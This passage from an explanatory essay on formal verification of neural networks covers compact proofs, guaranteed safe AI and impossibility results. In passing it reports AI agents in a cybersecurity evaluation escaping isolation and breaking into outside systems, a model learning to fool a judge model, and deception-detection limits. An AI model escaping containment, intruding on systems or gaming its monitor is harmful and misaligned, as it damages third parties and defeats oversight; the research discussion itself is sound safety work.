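| Safe effects over many steps | No, it depends on a sequence of outputs and their consequences | A description of the surroundings and of acceptable results | Proofs that a property of ordinary software holds on every pass through a loop |

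Honesty has the least obvious specification, because there may be no definite belief to compare with the output. Shkolnikov asked models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". When he later asked which option they had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. Every run had the same text up to that point, and therefore the same internal state, so the model could not have made a different secret choice in each run. When he wrote a secret choice into the prompt, the models assigned it a probability of about 99.9%. A model's later account of what it believed is therefore weak evidence that it lied earlier. Smith and colleagues note that a prompt can also change what a model believes, so two contradictory answers may both be honest.

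The deception check by Sahbane and colleagues avoids these difficulties because the games specify everything in advance. For every combination of chance events (two in the war game and six in the betting game), their program checks whether the signaller intends to influence the other player, what each player believes and whether that belief is true. If the program finds no deception in any combination, there is none for the chosen statement and the alternative policy used for comparison.

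Like a brute-force proof, the check goes through every case. Sahbane and colleagues acknowledge that this may be infeasible for larger problems, which might require random sampling. Each game also lasts only one round, and the other player's policy is fixed. The check still shows that it is possible to prove claims about deception when the listener, the goals and the possible situations all have exact descriptions.

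The last two properties in the table concern what a system does over time. The proofs listed for them are examples Gross gave Filan of what people verify about ordinary programs, whose code and permitted operations are exactly defined. AI agents are harder to specify. In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By Shkolnikov's account, they used tools over long runs, exchanged messages, escaped their intended isolation and broke into outside systems. He regards this as strong evidence of danger but not of deceptive motives, since the task supplied the goal and the surrounding software kept the agents working towards it. A score on a single output would miss much of this, because the same command may be harmless or part of an attack depending on where it is used.

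Average accuracy also gives weak guarantees over many steps, even when each step has a clear right answer. If every step draws its input from the certified distribution, the probability that all $n$ answers are right is at least

$$1 - n(1-b)$$

With the cubic bound of 0.9531, the guaranteed probability of making no errors falls to zero at 22 steps. It would fall more slowly if errors were independent, but the theorem doesn't establish independence. An agent's actions also affect what it encounters next, so its inputs may not follow the distribution for which the bound was certified. A guarantee would then need a mathematical description of the agent's surroundings, known as a world model in the guaranteed safe AI proposals.

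### A second model as the judge

Filan told Gross that he did not see what property one would prove about a very large model. Gross replied that another model could be used to define the property. For example, to prove that a language model never gives instructions for making a bomb, one could use a second model to classify whether each output contains such instructions. The theorem would then be about the second model's classifications.

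This fits the template. Let $J(\mathbf{t}, y)$ be 1 if the judge accepts the output $y$ for the input $\mathbf{t}$, and 0 otherwise. With fixed weights and a fixed question, the judge is an exact rule, so $J$ can replace $f$. The proof is harder because it must cover the judge's calculations as well as the model's.

The theorem would establish how often the judge accepts the outputs, which is different from how often they are safe. If the judge accepts at least a share $b$ of the outputs, and the unsafe outputs it wrongly accepts make up a share $m$ of all outputs, then

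$$\text{share of safe outputs} \;\ge\; b - m$$

If $b$ is 0.999 and $m$ is 0.02, at least 97.9% of the outputs are safe. But $m$ is unknown, and measuring it requires some other way to recognise unsafe outputs. The value of $m$ also depends on the model being examined. If training rewards a model for satisfying the judge, the model may learn to produce outputs that the judge wrongly accepts, so $m$ can rise even as $b$ increases.

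A judge that sees one output at a time is especially weak against deception, because it doesn't see the model's beliefs or how the model would have answered in other circumstances. Giving the judge access to the model's internal activity might help eventually. But the methods that Donnelly and colleagues tested could not reliably detect even when a model recognises a test, and Smith and colleagues argue that nobody has the examples needed to check a deception detector.

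Gross called the judge's approval a very weak proxy for safety, and hoped that people would learn from a sufficiently compact proof why the outputs look safe. That may be a good reason to look for such a proof, but the theorem still would not guarantee safety.

The choice of distribution causes a further problem. In the bomb example, Gross suggested a theorem covering sequences drawn uniformly up to some length. Readable requests for a bomb recipe would hardly affect a uniform average, so the theorem would protect against them only if it held for every sequence.

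### The browser that never prints unasked

Gross gave Filan an example of how much a proof without exceptions can achieve. Suppose someone proves that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks the print button. Unwanted printing is a minor nuisance, but the proof also rules out a serious danger, arbitrary remote code execution. An attacker who could run any program through the browser could make it print without a click, which the proof shows is impossible.

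The argument from the narrow property to the broad one depends on the fact that anyone who could run arbitrary code could also print. If the operating system separately blocked all printing without a click, the browser would never print unasked even if an attacker had complete control of it, so the proof would be no evidence against remote code execution. The argument also doesn't rule out attacks that don't require control of the browser, such as a fake banking page that persuades the user to type in a password.

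For a language model, a similar property might be that no prompt makes it output one particular meaningless string. A proof of this would show that no prompt gives a user complete control over the output, because a user with complete control could produce that string. But a developer could satisfy the property by adding a filter that deletes the string, and the filter would not stop harmful outputs.

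Deception is harder to exclude in this way. An attacker with complete control can produce any output, including the forbidden string, but a deceptive model may never produce that string. Using the browser argument against deception would require a simple output that every deceptive model must produce on at least one input. Nobody has proposed a convincing candidate in the work discussed here. In the war game, the signaller deceives by taking an action that an honest, strong signaller would also take, which suggests why such an output would be difficult to find.

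The browser argument fails if the theorem gives only an average. If the browser behaves correctly on 99.9999% of possible web pages, an attacker can still design one of the remaining pages and send it to the victim. Gross told Filan that showing the bad behaviour to be very rare does not give the property one wants.

On a finite domain, an average can rule out exceptions only if the bound is high enough to leave no room for a single error. With equal weights on the 16,777,216 Max-of-4 sequences, $b$ would have to be greater than

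$$1 - \frac{1}{16{,}777{,}216} \approx 0.99999994$$

No valid proof could show that a typical Max-of-4 model makes no errors, because the model gets thousands of sequences wrong. For a language model with $10^{470}$ possible inputs, the accuracy bound would have to be within $10^{-470}$ of 1 to rule out every error.

The cubic proof shows that the model is correct on every sequence in its certified set, so a program could accept only those sequences and reject the rest. Doing so would be pointless here, because checking whether a sequence is in the set requires first finding its largest number. It could be useful for tasks where recognising a certified input is much easier than finding the right answer.

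One could try to prove that the output for every input meets a weaker condition than correctness. Gross told Filan that the case-by-case method could also show that no input of a particular kind exists. For an auction program, one might try to prove that the answer never differs from the highest bid by more than 20. Such a bound would limit the damage from any wrong answer, whether the cause was a copying error or a hidden preference for one bidder. The Max-of-4 models may not satisfy this bound, and the published proofs do not address it.

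## How does the bound compare with what guaranteed safe AI requires?

A proved limit on the size of an auction program's errors would not show how those errors affect the bidders. A proof of those effects has to cover both the program and the environment it acts in. Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals that require proofs of this kind.

### The three parts of a guarantee

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components:

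- A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is right.

Dalrymple works at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder, and his co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They argue that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in a powerful system. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

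The definition also sets a condition for each component. The specification should reflect how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The verifier must give a quantitative assurance, such as a proof or a limit on the probability of failure. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification and should be conservative where feasible.

An appendix to the paper puts this more exactly. A policy $\pi$ chooses actions on the basis of past observations and actions. The world model $m$ takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions for what happens next. It returns a set because the modellers may not know which distribution is right. The specification $\psi$ gives each pair of policy and world model a score from 0 to 1, and the verifier $V_\psi$ computes that score or a range that contains it. The system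 qualifies if

$$V_\psi(\pi, m) \;\text{ lies in a permissible set, such as } [0.999999,\, 1]$$

Guaranteed safe AI requires a world model because safety usually depends on outcomes. In the earlier heating example, three rooms could freeze even though the model correctly picked the highest temperature every time.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component on a scale, according to how much safety it would provide if it worked as intended.

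| Component | Lowest levels | Middle levels | Highest levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none, with assumptions left implicit in the training data; 1: a learned black-box simulator | 2: learned causal models, tested against models that people have made; 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physics; 5: none, because the specification holds in every possible world |
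| Specification (0–7) | 0: none; 1: the intuitions of human judges; 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties; 4: logical formulas with learned components for human concepts; 5: AI-written parts that people have audited | 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive properties; 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no quantitative result; 1–3: tests of increasing rigour | 4–5: automated searches for failures; 6–7: searches that would cover every input if they ran forever | 8: a search with a known coverage at any moment; 9: a sound limit on the probability of failure; 10: the same, with a proof people can read |

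In their view, a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. The levels can differ within one system, so an engineer might model a sensor rigorously and the people around it only roughly. Gross's suggestion of asking a second AI model whether an output is harmful would be a level 2 specification.

### Where the Max-of-4 theorem falls on these scales

The Max-of-4 theorem fits the formal definition, with some parts nearly empty. The observation is a sequence of four numbers, and the action is the number the model outputs. The world model draws each sequence uniformly at random, whatever the model answered before. The specification's score is the probability that the output equals the largest number, which is the true accuracy $\bar{s}$. The verifier is the procedure $C$ together with the argument $Q$, and it returns the range

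$$V_\psi(\pi, m) = [\,C(\mathcal{M}),\, 1\,]$$

For a model with the average cubic bound, this range is [0.9531, 1]. The model qualifies if the permissible set is [0.95, 1] and fails if it is [0.99, 1].

The verifier is the strong component. The theorem proves that the probability of failure is at most 1 − 0.9531, or 4.69%, so the verifier reaches level 9. It falls short of level 10 because people can read $Q$ but not the 34 million operations of the trace.

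Level 9, however, requires only a sound bound, which need not be useful. The empty proof's bound of 0% is sound, and because the proof takes one line, it even reaches level 10. Brute force also reaches level 9. The scale therefore barely reflects what Gross and colleagues were trying to achieve, a tight bound with little computation. In the formal definition, only the permissible set excludes useless bounds.

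The specification is at about level 3, since people wrote it by hand for one limited property. "Output the largest number" is exact and easy to check, but it has nothing to do with risk, so the condition about what society accepts doesn't apply.

The world model is harder to grade. It is a uniform distribution, which anyone can audit quickly, and that suggests level 3 or higher. But it describes no consequences, because nothing happens after the transformer answers. The transformer is right on every sequence in the certified set, however often each one occurs, so the distribution is needed only to turn that set into an average. The guarantee for each sequence resembles level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world.

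The theorem has a strong verifier, and its other two components, the world model and the specification, are easy to write down because the task is simple. In most safety problems, by contrast, people know roughly what they fear but can't specify it exactly.

Dalrymple and colleagues place proofs based on interpretability outside their programme, as an alternative route to quantitative guarantees. On this route, researchers extract an understandable policy from a network and prove things about it directly. It differs from guaranteed safe AI because it has no world model separate from the policy. They suspect that it may often be the harder route, since a policy can be more complicated than the world it acts in. In chess, for example, the rules fit on a page but a policy that plays well does not. They treat which route is easier in a given field as an open empirical question. The Max-of-4 case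 fits their suspicion, since the world can be described in one line and the policy has 8,320 weights.

### The same exercise for DNA screening

The paper sketches eight applications. Some are practical now or will be soon, while others, such as stabilising the climate, are far more ambitious. The table compares two of the eight with the Max-of-4 theorem.

| | Max-of-4 | Translating code | Screening DNA orders |
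|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Four numbers drawn at random, and an answer without consequences | Limits on the program's inputs and on what an attacker can do | How the structure of molecules relates to disease |
| Specification | The output is the largest number | The new program does the same as the old one and lacks certain security flaws | Reject sequences that could help make pathogens or toxins, and accept beneficial ones |
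| What the proof covers | Average accuracy of the network | Each translated program | The risk of each sequence |

Laboratories order custom DNA from companies that make it, and a dangerous order could help someone make a pathogen. The paper proposes an AI system that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a cautious limit. There are $4^{1000}$, or about $10^{602}$, possible sequences of 1,000 letters, but the system only has to judge the one that the customer ordered.

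The difficulty is in the other two components. Anyone can work out the right answer for any input in the Max-of-4 task, but the right answer for a DNA sequence depends on what the molecule would do in a human body, which no theory predicts reliably. A simulator trained on data would be a level 1 world model, causal models that biologists had audited would be level 3, and a model that derived the effects from physics would be level 4. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that someone has to measure.

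The specification needs a definition of harm, and the paper offers one as a starting point. The definition uses a causal model, a set of equations for how some events cause others. Each outcome has a utility from 0 to 1, and a default utility represents what would be normal in the situation. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome with a utility below the default and a different event would have led to a better outcome.

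Suppose the screening system wrongly rejects a hospital's order and a patient recovers slowly. Suppose also that this outcome has a utility of 0.5, the fast recovery the order would have allowed has a utility of 0.9, and the default is 0.7. The rejection caused harm, because 0.5 is below the default and accepting the order would have led to 0.9. If the default were 0.4, the rejection would not have caused harm. The definition is exact, but someone has to choose the default, assign the utilities and supply the causal model. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that applying it to a complex world would be a challenge, "to put it mildly".

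They also mention a much narrower goal, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The specification would be a list of sequences and a rule for matching orders against it. It would need almost no biology, and existing software verification methods could handle much of the proof. This would be much like the Max-of-4 theorem, with an exact specification, a strong verifier and hardly any world model. But the proof would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

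For systems that act over many steps, the world model's own errors also add up. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula. If a policy provably meets its specification for $n$ steps in the world model, and the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, then the policy meets the specification in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If the world model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of error at each step, the probability that it has made no error is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000, however good the verifier is. The Max-of-4 theorem has no such error term because its world model is stipulated, so it cannot be wrong.

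### Proving the output instead of the network

The last row of the table obscures an important difference in what is proved. The Max-of-4 theorem is about a network, whereas the proofs in the two applications are about something the AI system produces, such as a program or a decision on one order. The network that produced it can remain a black box.

In the Max-of-4 task, a short program could check that each answer is one of the four inputs and that no input is larger, and block any answer that fails. Every answer that gets through would be correct, even if someone chose the model's weights maliciously. With an average model, the program would block about one answer in 1,250. The cubic proof takes far more work and guarantees only about 95% accuracy.

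For this task the check is pointless, because finding the largest of four numbers is as easy as checking it. For other tasks, checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. A timetable without clashes may take a long time to find but is quick to check, and a small program can check a mathematical proof that took years to find. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a checker for formal proofs needs only a few hundred lines of code, so people can understand the checker without understanding the AI system or the proof. In their proposed arrangement, the AI system submits its output with a proof, and nothing is released unless the checker accepts it.

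Gross told Filan that proving things about outputs made much more sense than proving things about the network. His work on compact proofs had shown him how hard the latter is. He also argued that the systems with the highest stakes should be as predictable as possible, so a general language model is a poor choice for a critical part. He thought it would be better to have the model write a program that does most of the job, since the program would take much less computation to run and be easier to reason about.

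Filan objected that people still fly planes and direct air traffic, apparently because nobody can write programs that do these jobs as well. If the best available controller is a messy system that nobody can fully analyse, insisting on simple code might make things worse. Gross accepted that this could happen. Even then, he would simplify the network, extract an understanding of how it works, and have an AI system write a new version from scratch on the same principles, rather than start by trying to prove something about the existing network. Interpretability would help produce the new code, and the proof would be about that code.

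Cost has been the main obstacle to verifying software. Gross said that a verified program usually needs 10 to 100 lines of proof for each line of code. The Linux operating system has about 30 million lines, so verifying it would take between 300 million and 3 billion. People could never write that much, but AI systems might. In the 2025 interview, he judged that the leading models could already write simple proofs about software, which tend to be long and tedious rather than deep. He saw three remaining problems:

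- There is much less training data for proof assistants than for popular programming languages.
- A program with a small mistake may still be useful, whereas a proof with a small mistake is not a proof.
- Proof assistants can slow down sharply as programs grow. In his doctoral thesis, he estimated that one such check would take more than 4,000 millennia.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose training AI systems specifically for this work. Such a system would interact only with a theorem prover and learn from mathematics and computer science. They argue it could become an expert at proofs without learning much about the outside world, which would limit the harm it could do.

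A proof about an output still needs a specification and often a world model. Suppose a C function averages two whole numbers by adding them and halving the sum. Many programs store whole numbers in a format that can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If both inputs are 2 billion, their sum is too large, and the C standard does not define what happens next. An AI system that translates the function into Rust, another programming language, might prove that the two versions agree whenever both inputs are below 1 billion. That condition is a small world model. If another part of the program passes in a larger number, the proof is still valid but doesn't cover that input. And if the original function was meant to compute something other than the average, a translation proven to match it will contain the same mistake.

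For code, such assumptions are often short enough to write down. This is harder for a household robot's plan, because its safety depends on the floor, the furniture and the people in the room. Proving that the network's outputs are safe, rather than the network itself, makes verification much easier but doesn't make the environment any easier to model.

### The dispute over the world model

Zac Hatfield-Dodds sets out several objections in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests programs by searching for inputs that violate a stated property. He likes formal verification and wants it to be one approach among several, as Dalrymple and colleagues do, but he thinks some papers promise too much.

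He argues first that the weights of AI models are intractable to verify. Even a model with a few billion weights, very small by current standards, is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. The Max-of-4 model is hundreds of thousands of times smaller, so this objection does not apply to the theorem Gross and colleagues proved, but it does apply to proving a similar theorem for a language model. Guaranteed safe AI can partly avoid the problem by checking outputs.

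His related point, that computers don't calculate with real numbers, does apply to the Max-of-4 theorem. He calls conclusions that ignore rounding "completely irrelevant". The brute-force run showed that this is too strong for this model, but it is a fair warning where no such run is possible.

Hatfield-Dodds also thinks that a world model only replaces the question of whether a system is safe with the question of whether the world model is accurate. He would rather put the effort into threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't.

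Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world. A world model makes those assumptions explicit, so regulators and outside experts can challenge them. The model can also include its own uncertainty, and a monitor can watch for signs that it is wrong while the system is running. Their example of a self-driving car includes a backup controller that takes over when conditions leave the range the model covers. Switching off a moving car would be dangerous, so the backup still has to meet safety requirements, but the list is shorter and relies on weaker assumptions.

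This is a good answer to the charge that world models are pointless, but it doesn't show that anyone can build one accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that reliably carries out complicated plans, and that if a system can do that, accurate models of the relevant parts of the world must be possible. Even if they are possible, people may not be able to use them. A capable system's knowledge of the world may be spread across billions of weights, and a model that people can't read would be at level 1 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale.

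"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" expresses doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and easy to interpret. It suggests instead specifying a set of things a person might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. This works like the worst-case assumptions in a compact proof and has the same drawback. If a car's world model allows any pedestrian to step into the road at any moment, hardly any speed is provably safe. If the model assumes that nobody will step out suddenly, the guarantee no longer holds when somebody does.

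The physical world raises similar problems. Nobody can calculate how a human body behaves from the laws that govern its particles, even though Dalrymple and colleagues say, with some reason, that current physics is accurate for everything that matters to today's AI systems. Biologists have only partial rules for the levels between particles and the whole body, and a detailed simulation would also need measurements of the body's starting state that nobody can take. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose that DNA synthesisers should have to prove each sequence safe for humans, which Hatfield-Dodds thinks would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

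Engineers design bridges using experimentally confirmed models of steel and concrete, not particle physics, and they choose designs that those models can handle. According to figures that Dalrymple and colleagues cite, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Someone who designs a system to be verifiable, such as a synthesiser that checks orders against a list, doesn't need a verification method that works for every possible system.

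The comparison with bridges is limited because design rules work there for engineers who want the bridge to stand. An AI system that searches millions of designs for one that satisfies the rules may find one that exploits a gap in them, whether or not it intends to. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise this danger as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. They conclude that specifications for capable systems may have to be very accurate. The search could exploit gaps in the world model in the same way.

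None of this affects the Max-of-4 theorem as a statement about 16,777,216 sequences. This matters when someone uses the bound to predict how often the model will be right in deployment, because that prediction assumes that real inputs are uniformly distributed over those sequences.

Hatfield-Dodds's last objection is to using verified software in place of general AI. He welcomes verified tools, but he doubts that hand-written programs will match machine learning at the tasks where it does best, so people will keep using networks for those. He also thinks that limiting AI to being a tool is unstable. Someone can always ask the tool which action would be best, pass the answer to a robot and repeat, which makes the tool an agent. A guarantee that depends on a checker between the AI system and the world holds only while people keep the checker in place. His objection applies to the larger programme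 and to Gross's preference for verified code, but not to a theorem about one network.

Another difficulty for both is that a certificate describes a particular system, and someone who uses an AI service over the internet cannot tell whether the service is running that system. This matters because Dalrymple and colleagues hope that proof certificates will let parties who don't trust one another verify each other's AI systems, as inspections have done for nuclear treaties. A user of the Max-of-4 model can compare its weights file with the one on the certificate, but checking a rival country's data centre would require physical access or hardware that reveals tampering. Dalrymple and colleagues include such hardware in their plans, building on the work of Tegmark and Omohundro.

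### Impossibility results

Two recent papers argue that mathematics itself limits what anyone can guarantee about advanced AI. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, consider a system that either answers a question or declines to. They use three definitions:

- The system is safe if it never makes a false claim.
- It is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
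- It is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system can be all three. The argument adapts 1930s work by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. Take a system $A$ that examines programs and reports whether they always stop, and assume for simplicity that $A$ itself always stops. Then write a program $G$ that runs $A$ on $G$'s own code. If $A$ reports that $G$ stops, $G$ loops forever. Otherwise, $G$ stops at once.

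If $A$ reported that $G$ stops, the report would be false. A safe system makes no false reports, so $A$ does not report this, and therefore $G$ stops. Anyone who trusts that $A$ is safe thus has a short proof that $G$ stops, and can solve a problem that $A$ cannot. Someone unsure whether $A$ is safe could not complete the proof either.

Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a finite version of this result, so a finite domain alone does not exempt the Max-of-4 theorem. The finite version concerns whether one point in a graph, which is a network of points and links, can be reached from another. For any size $T$ and any safe and trusted system without randomness, there is a graph of that size on which the system has to decline to answer unless it runs for nearly $T$ steps, even though a person can prove in a few lines that the point is out of reach. They also show that a similar limit applies to a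 weaker kind of safety, in which the system's stated probabilities need only be within 0.25 of the true ones.

The Max-of-4 theorem doesn't conflict with these proofs because its inputs can't refer to the model. Each proof needs a problem that contains a description of the system meant to solve it, and four numbers from 0 to 63 cannot describe a program that runs the Max-of-4 model and does the opposite. The model also fails the definition of safety, because it never declines to answer and gives thousands of wrong answers. An ordinary program that finds the largest of four numbers would be safe, trusted and as good as any human at that task, without contradicting the result.

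Panigrahy and Sharan's result rules out a system that matches humans on every problem without ever being wrong, but not a useful system that sometimes declines to answer. They note that their definitions are strict, that looser ones may be enough in practice, and that a safe and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) draws the more sweeping conclusion that AI which is both general and verifiably safe is not a realistic engineering target. He defines a safety property as any property of the function a program computes that some programs have and others lack. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. The problem remains for finite machines, because Boris Trakhtenbrot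 proved that no algorithm can decide which statements hold for all finite structures.

His theorems concern a verifier that must give the right verdict on every system. He accepts that exhaustive search can settle a safety property for one fixed finite structure, as the brute-force proof does for a Max-of-4 model, but adds that the search can be hopelessly slow in the worst case. He overstates this when he rules out any method faster than exponential time, because his assumption rules out only polynomial time. Worst-case slowness is the reason for seeking compact proofs, and it does not rule them out for particular networks.

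The procedure $C$ works for every set of weights of its architecture, but it isn't the universal verifier that these theorems forbid. It covers only one kind of network, which always finishes its calculation, and it doesn't have to reach a verdict. It is sound but incomplete, so when it can't show that a model is accurate, it returns a low number.

A verifier for guaranteed safe AI could work the same way, approving systems that come with a proof and rejecting the rest, including some that are safe. The theorems imply that no verifier can avoid both wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections for all programs. They don't show how many useful systems a cautious verifier would reject, which is what matters to someone building a verifier.

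Gumbau Mezquita extends his argument to systems that rewrite themselves. Under certain conditions on how the system changes, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the next version will still have the property. He infers that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a permanent certificate. Developers could instead refuse any update that lacks a proof that it preserves the property. This would block some harmless improvements, and he regards such measures as sacrificing generality, speed or exactness. The issue does not arise for the Max-of-4 model because it does not rewrite its own weights.

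## Do such proofs extend to larger models and harder tasks?

The impossibility results leave room for a cautious verifier that approves some networks and rejects the rest. How useful it would be depends on whether anyone can write compact proofs for networks that do more than pick the largest of a few numbers. Gross has worked with three groups that tried harder tasks. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, analysed networks that contain an MLP. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, moved from addition to more complicated group operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* concerns small language models.

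| Task | Network | Inputs | Result of the compact method | Cost against brute force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding modulo 59 | One layer, with an MLP of 512 neurons | 3,481 pairs | A limit on the error of the MLP's main step, but no accuracy bound | About 69,000 steps instead of 228 million, for the MLP alone |
| Combining permutations of five objects | One hidden layer | 14,400 pairs | At least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks | 0.75 seconds instead of 2.20 |
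| Writing simple stories | Four layers, 33 million weights | 2.1 million stories | No useful bound on the whole model | Unknown |

The step counts in the first row come from putting the network's dimensions into the group's formulas, and they ignore constant factors.

### Modular addition

Adding modulo 59 means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 59, so 50 + 20 gives 11. Checking all 3,481 possible inputs takes almost no time and shows that the trained networks are right on every one. The task is interesting because the network has an MLP, which the Max-of-4 model lacks. The MLP alone has about 131,000 weights, nearly 16 times as many as the whole Max-of-4 model.

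Each neuron in the MLP adds up its inputs and applies ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without ReLU, one could multiply the weight matrices together and study the resulting table, as the Max-of-4 proofs do. With ReLU, the matrices' combined effect depends on which neurons are at zero, which varies by input. Gross told Filan that multiplying matrices is feasible even in large networks, and that these non-linear steps are the hardest part to compress.

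Earlier researchers had already worked out most of the algorithm. The network places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $ka$, measured in 59ths of a turn, where $k$ is a frequency. The model that Yip and colleagues studied most closely uses the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. The network then averages the points for $a$ and $b$, which gives a point at the halfway angle, $k(a+b)/2$. The MLP doubles this angle. Finally, the network scores each possible answer $c$ in proportion to $\cos(k(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is the right answer.

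Nobody had explained how the MLP doubles the angle. Researchers knew that it did so only because they had run it on every input. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron works mainly at one frequency and has its own phase $\phi_i$, a fixed shift in angle. Apart from a scaling factor that is the same for all neurons of that frequency, the neuron adds the following to the score of $c$:

$$w_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi_i\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi_i)$$

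The phase in the second cosine is almost exactly twice the phase in the first, and the phases of different neurons lie at roughly even intervals around the circle. Each neuron's contribution is therefore like the area of a thin rectangle with width $w_i$, and the rectangles together approximate the area under a curve:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

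The right-hand side is the score the algorithm needs. The MLP computes it by numerical integration, using an average of 128 neurons for each of the four frequencies.

This explanation makes a short bound possible because the steepness of a curve limits how far a sum of rectangles can differ from the true area. Yip and colleagues split ReLU into a linear half, which is easy to compress, and a half that takes the absolute value. For the second half, the slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so moving a distance $d$ from the point where a neuron samples the curve changes its height by at most $2d$. Adding up these maximum changes gives a limit on the error that holds for every $a$, $b$ and $c$ at once. A further term allows for phases that are not exactly double. The program makes only one pass over the neurons and never runs the model on an input.

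For the four frequencies, the limits are between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size. The group measured the actual errors by brute force and found that they are only 3% to 5%. The group also trained 150 more models. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency on its input and output sides. Across the 358 combinations of model and frequency from these 100 models, the integral was a good approximation in 82%, with a median limit of 40%, compared with 85% for a naive bound.

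The bound is loose because the proof has to treat the errors as if they all added up, when in fact they partly cancel. The sum is too high where rectangles overlap and too low where they leave gaps. Gross told Filan that the group understands which points the network has picked, but not why those points give such a good approximation.

A limit of 50% is non-vacuous for the integral but would not be enough to certify the answers. At frequency 12, an answer that is wrong by 5 gets 99.4% of the right answer's score, because $12 \times 5 = 60$ is almost exactly one full turn. The network relies on its other frequencies to separate the two. An error of up to half the score could easily outweigh that difference. The group did not derive an accuracy bound from these limits.

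The account of the algorithm was also incomplete. When $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides of the circle, their average falls near the centre, and the scores for that frequency shrink almost to zero. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons also carry a weaker signal at double their main frequency, which raises the right answer's score in these cases.

### Combining permutations

A permutation of five objects is a way of rearranging them, such as swapping the first and the third. There are 120 such permutations, and applying one after another always gives one of the 120. The networks in this project receive two permutations and should output the result of combining them. Mathematicians call a collection of operations that combine in this way a group, and addition modulo 59 is a simpler example.

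Two earlier teams studied the same type of network and disagreed about how it worked. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) argued that it represents permutations as matrices and multiplies them. Stander and colleagues (2024) argued that its neurons sort permutations into classes called cosets, such as all those that move the first object to the third position.

Wu and colleagues found a structure that both teams had missed. The matrices rearrange a small set of vectors among themselves. In the main example, there are five such vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions. The network has neurons for each ordered pair of vectors $b$ and $b'$, and together they compute a score for every candidate answer $z$:

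$$f(z \mid x,y) = -\sum_{b,\,b'} b^{\top}\rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})\,b'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[a^{\top}(b-b')\right]$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the two inputs, $x^{-1}$ is the permutation that undoes $x$, $\rho$ turns a permutation into its matrix, and $a$ is a fixed vector. If $z$ is the right answer, $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$ leaves everything in place, and the product $b^{\top}b'$ is largest when $b$ and $b'$ are the same vector. The terms where they are the same drop out because ReLU of zero is zero, so the formula doesn't subtract the largest products for the right answer.

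The logit for a candidate answer $z$ depends on the inputs $x$ and $y$ only through $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$. An idealised network that followed the formula exactly would therefore give the right answer the same lead on every input. If it was right on one pair of permutations, it would be right on all 14,400, so the proof has to run it only once. The real weights differ from the ideal ones, and the proof bounds how much this difference could change the logits for each input. If the right answer leads by 10 in the idealised network and the difference can reduce that lead by at most 8, the real network is right on that input.

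All 100 networks were perfectly accurate. The certified bound was at least 95% for 45 of them, but the average was only 50.4%, because most bounds were either close to 100% or exactly 0%. The failed proofs led Wu and colleagues to 45 networks that did not fit their explanation. In some, $a$ varied between neurons, and in others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. The average bound for the remaining 55 was 91.7%.

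Neither of the earlier explanations was enough for a useful bound. Wu and colleagues turned the coset explanation into a proof, which gave an accuracy bound of 0% for every network. Many different sets of weights fit that explanation, including some that would perform badly, and the proof had to assume the worst of them. Wu and colleagues do not conclude that the coset explanation is false. The networks do have the property that Stander and colleagues described, and a cleverer proof might have given a better bound.

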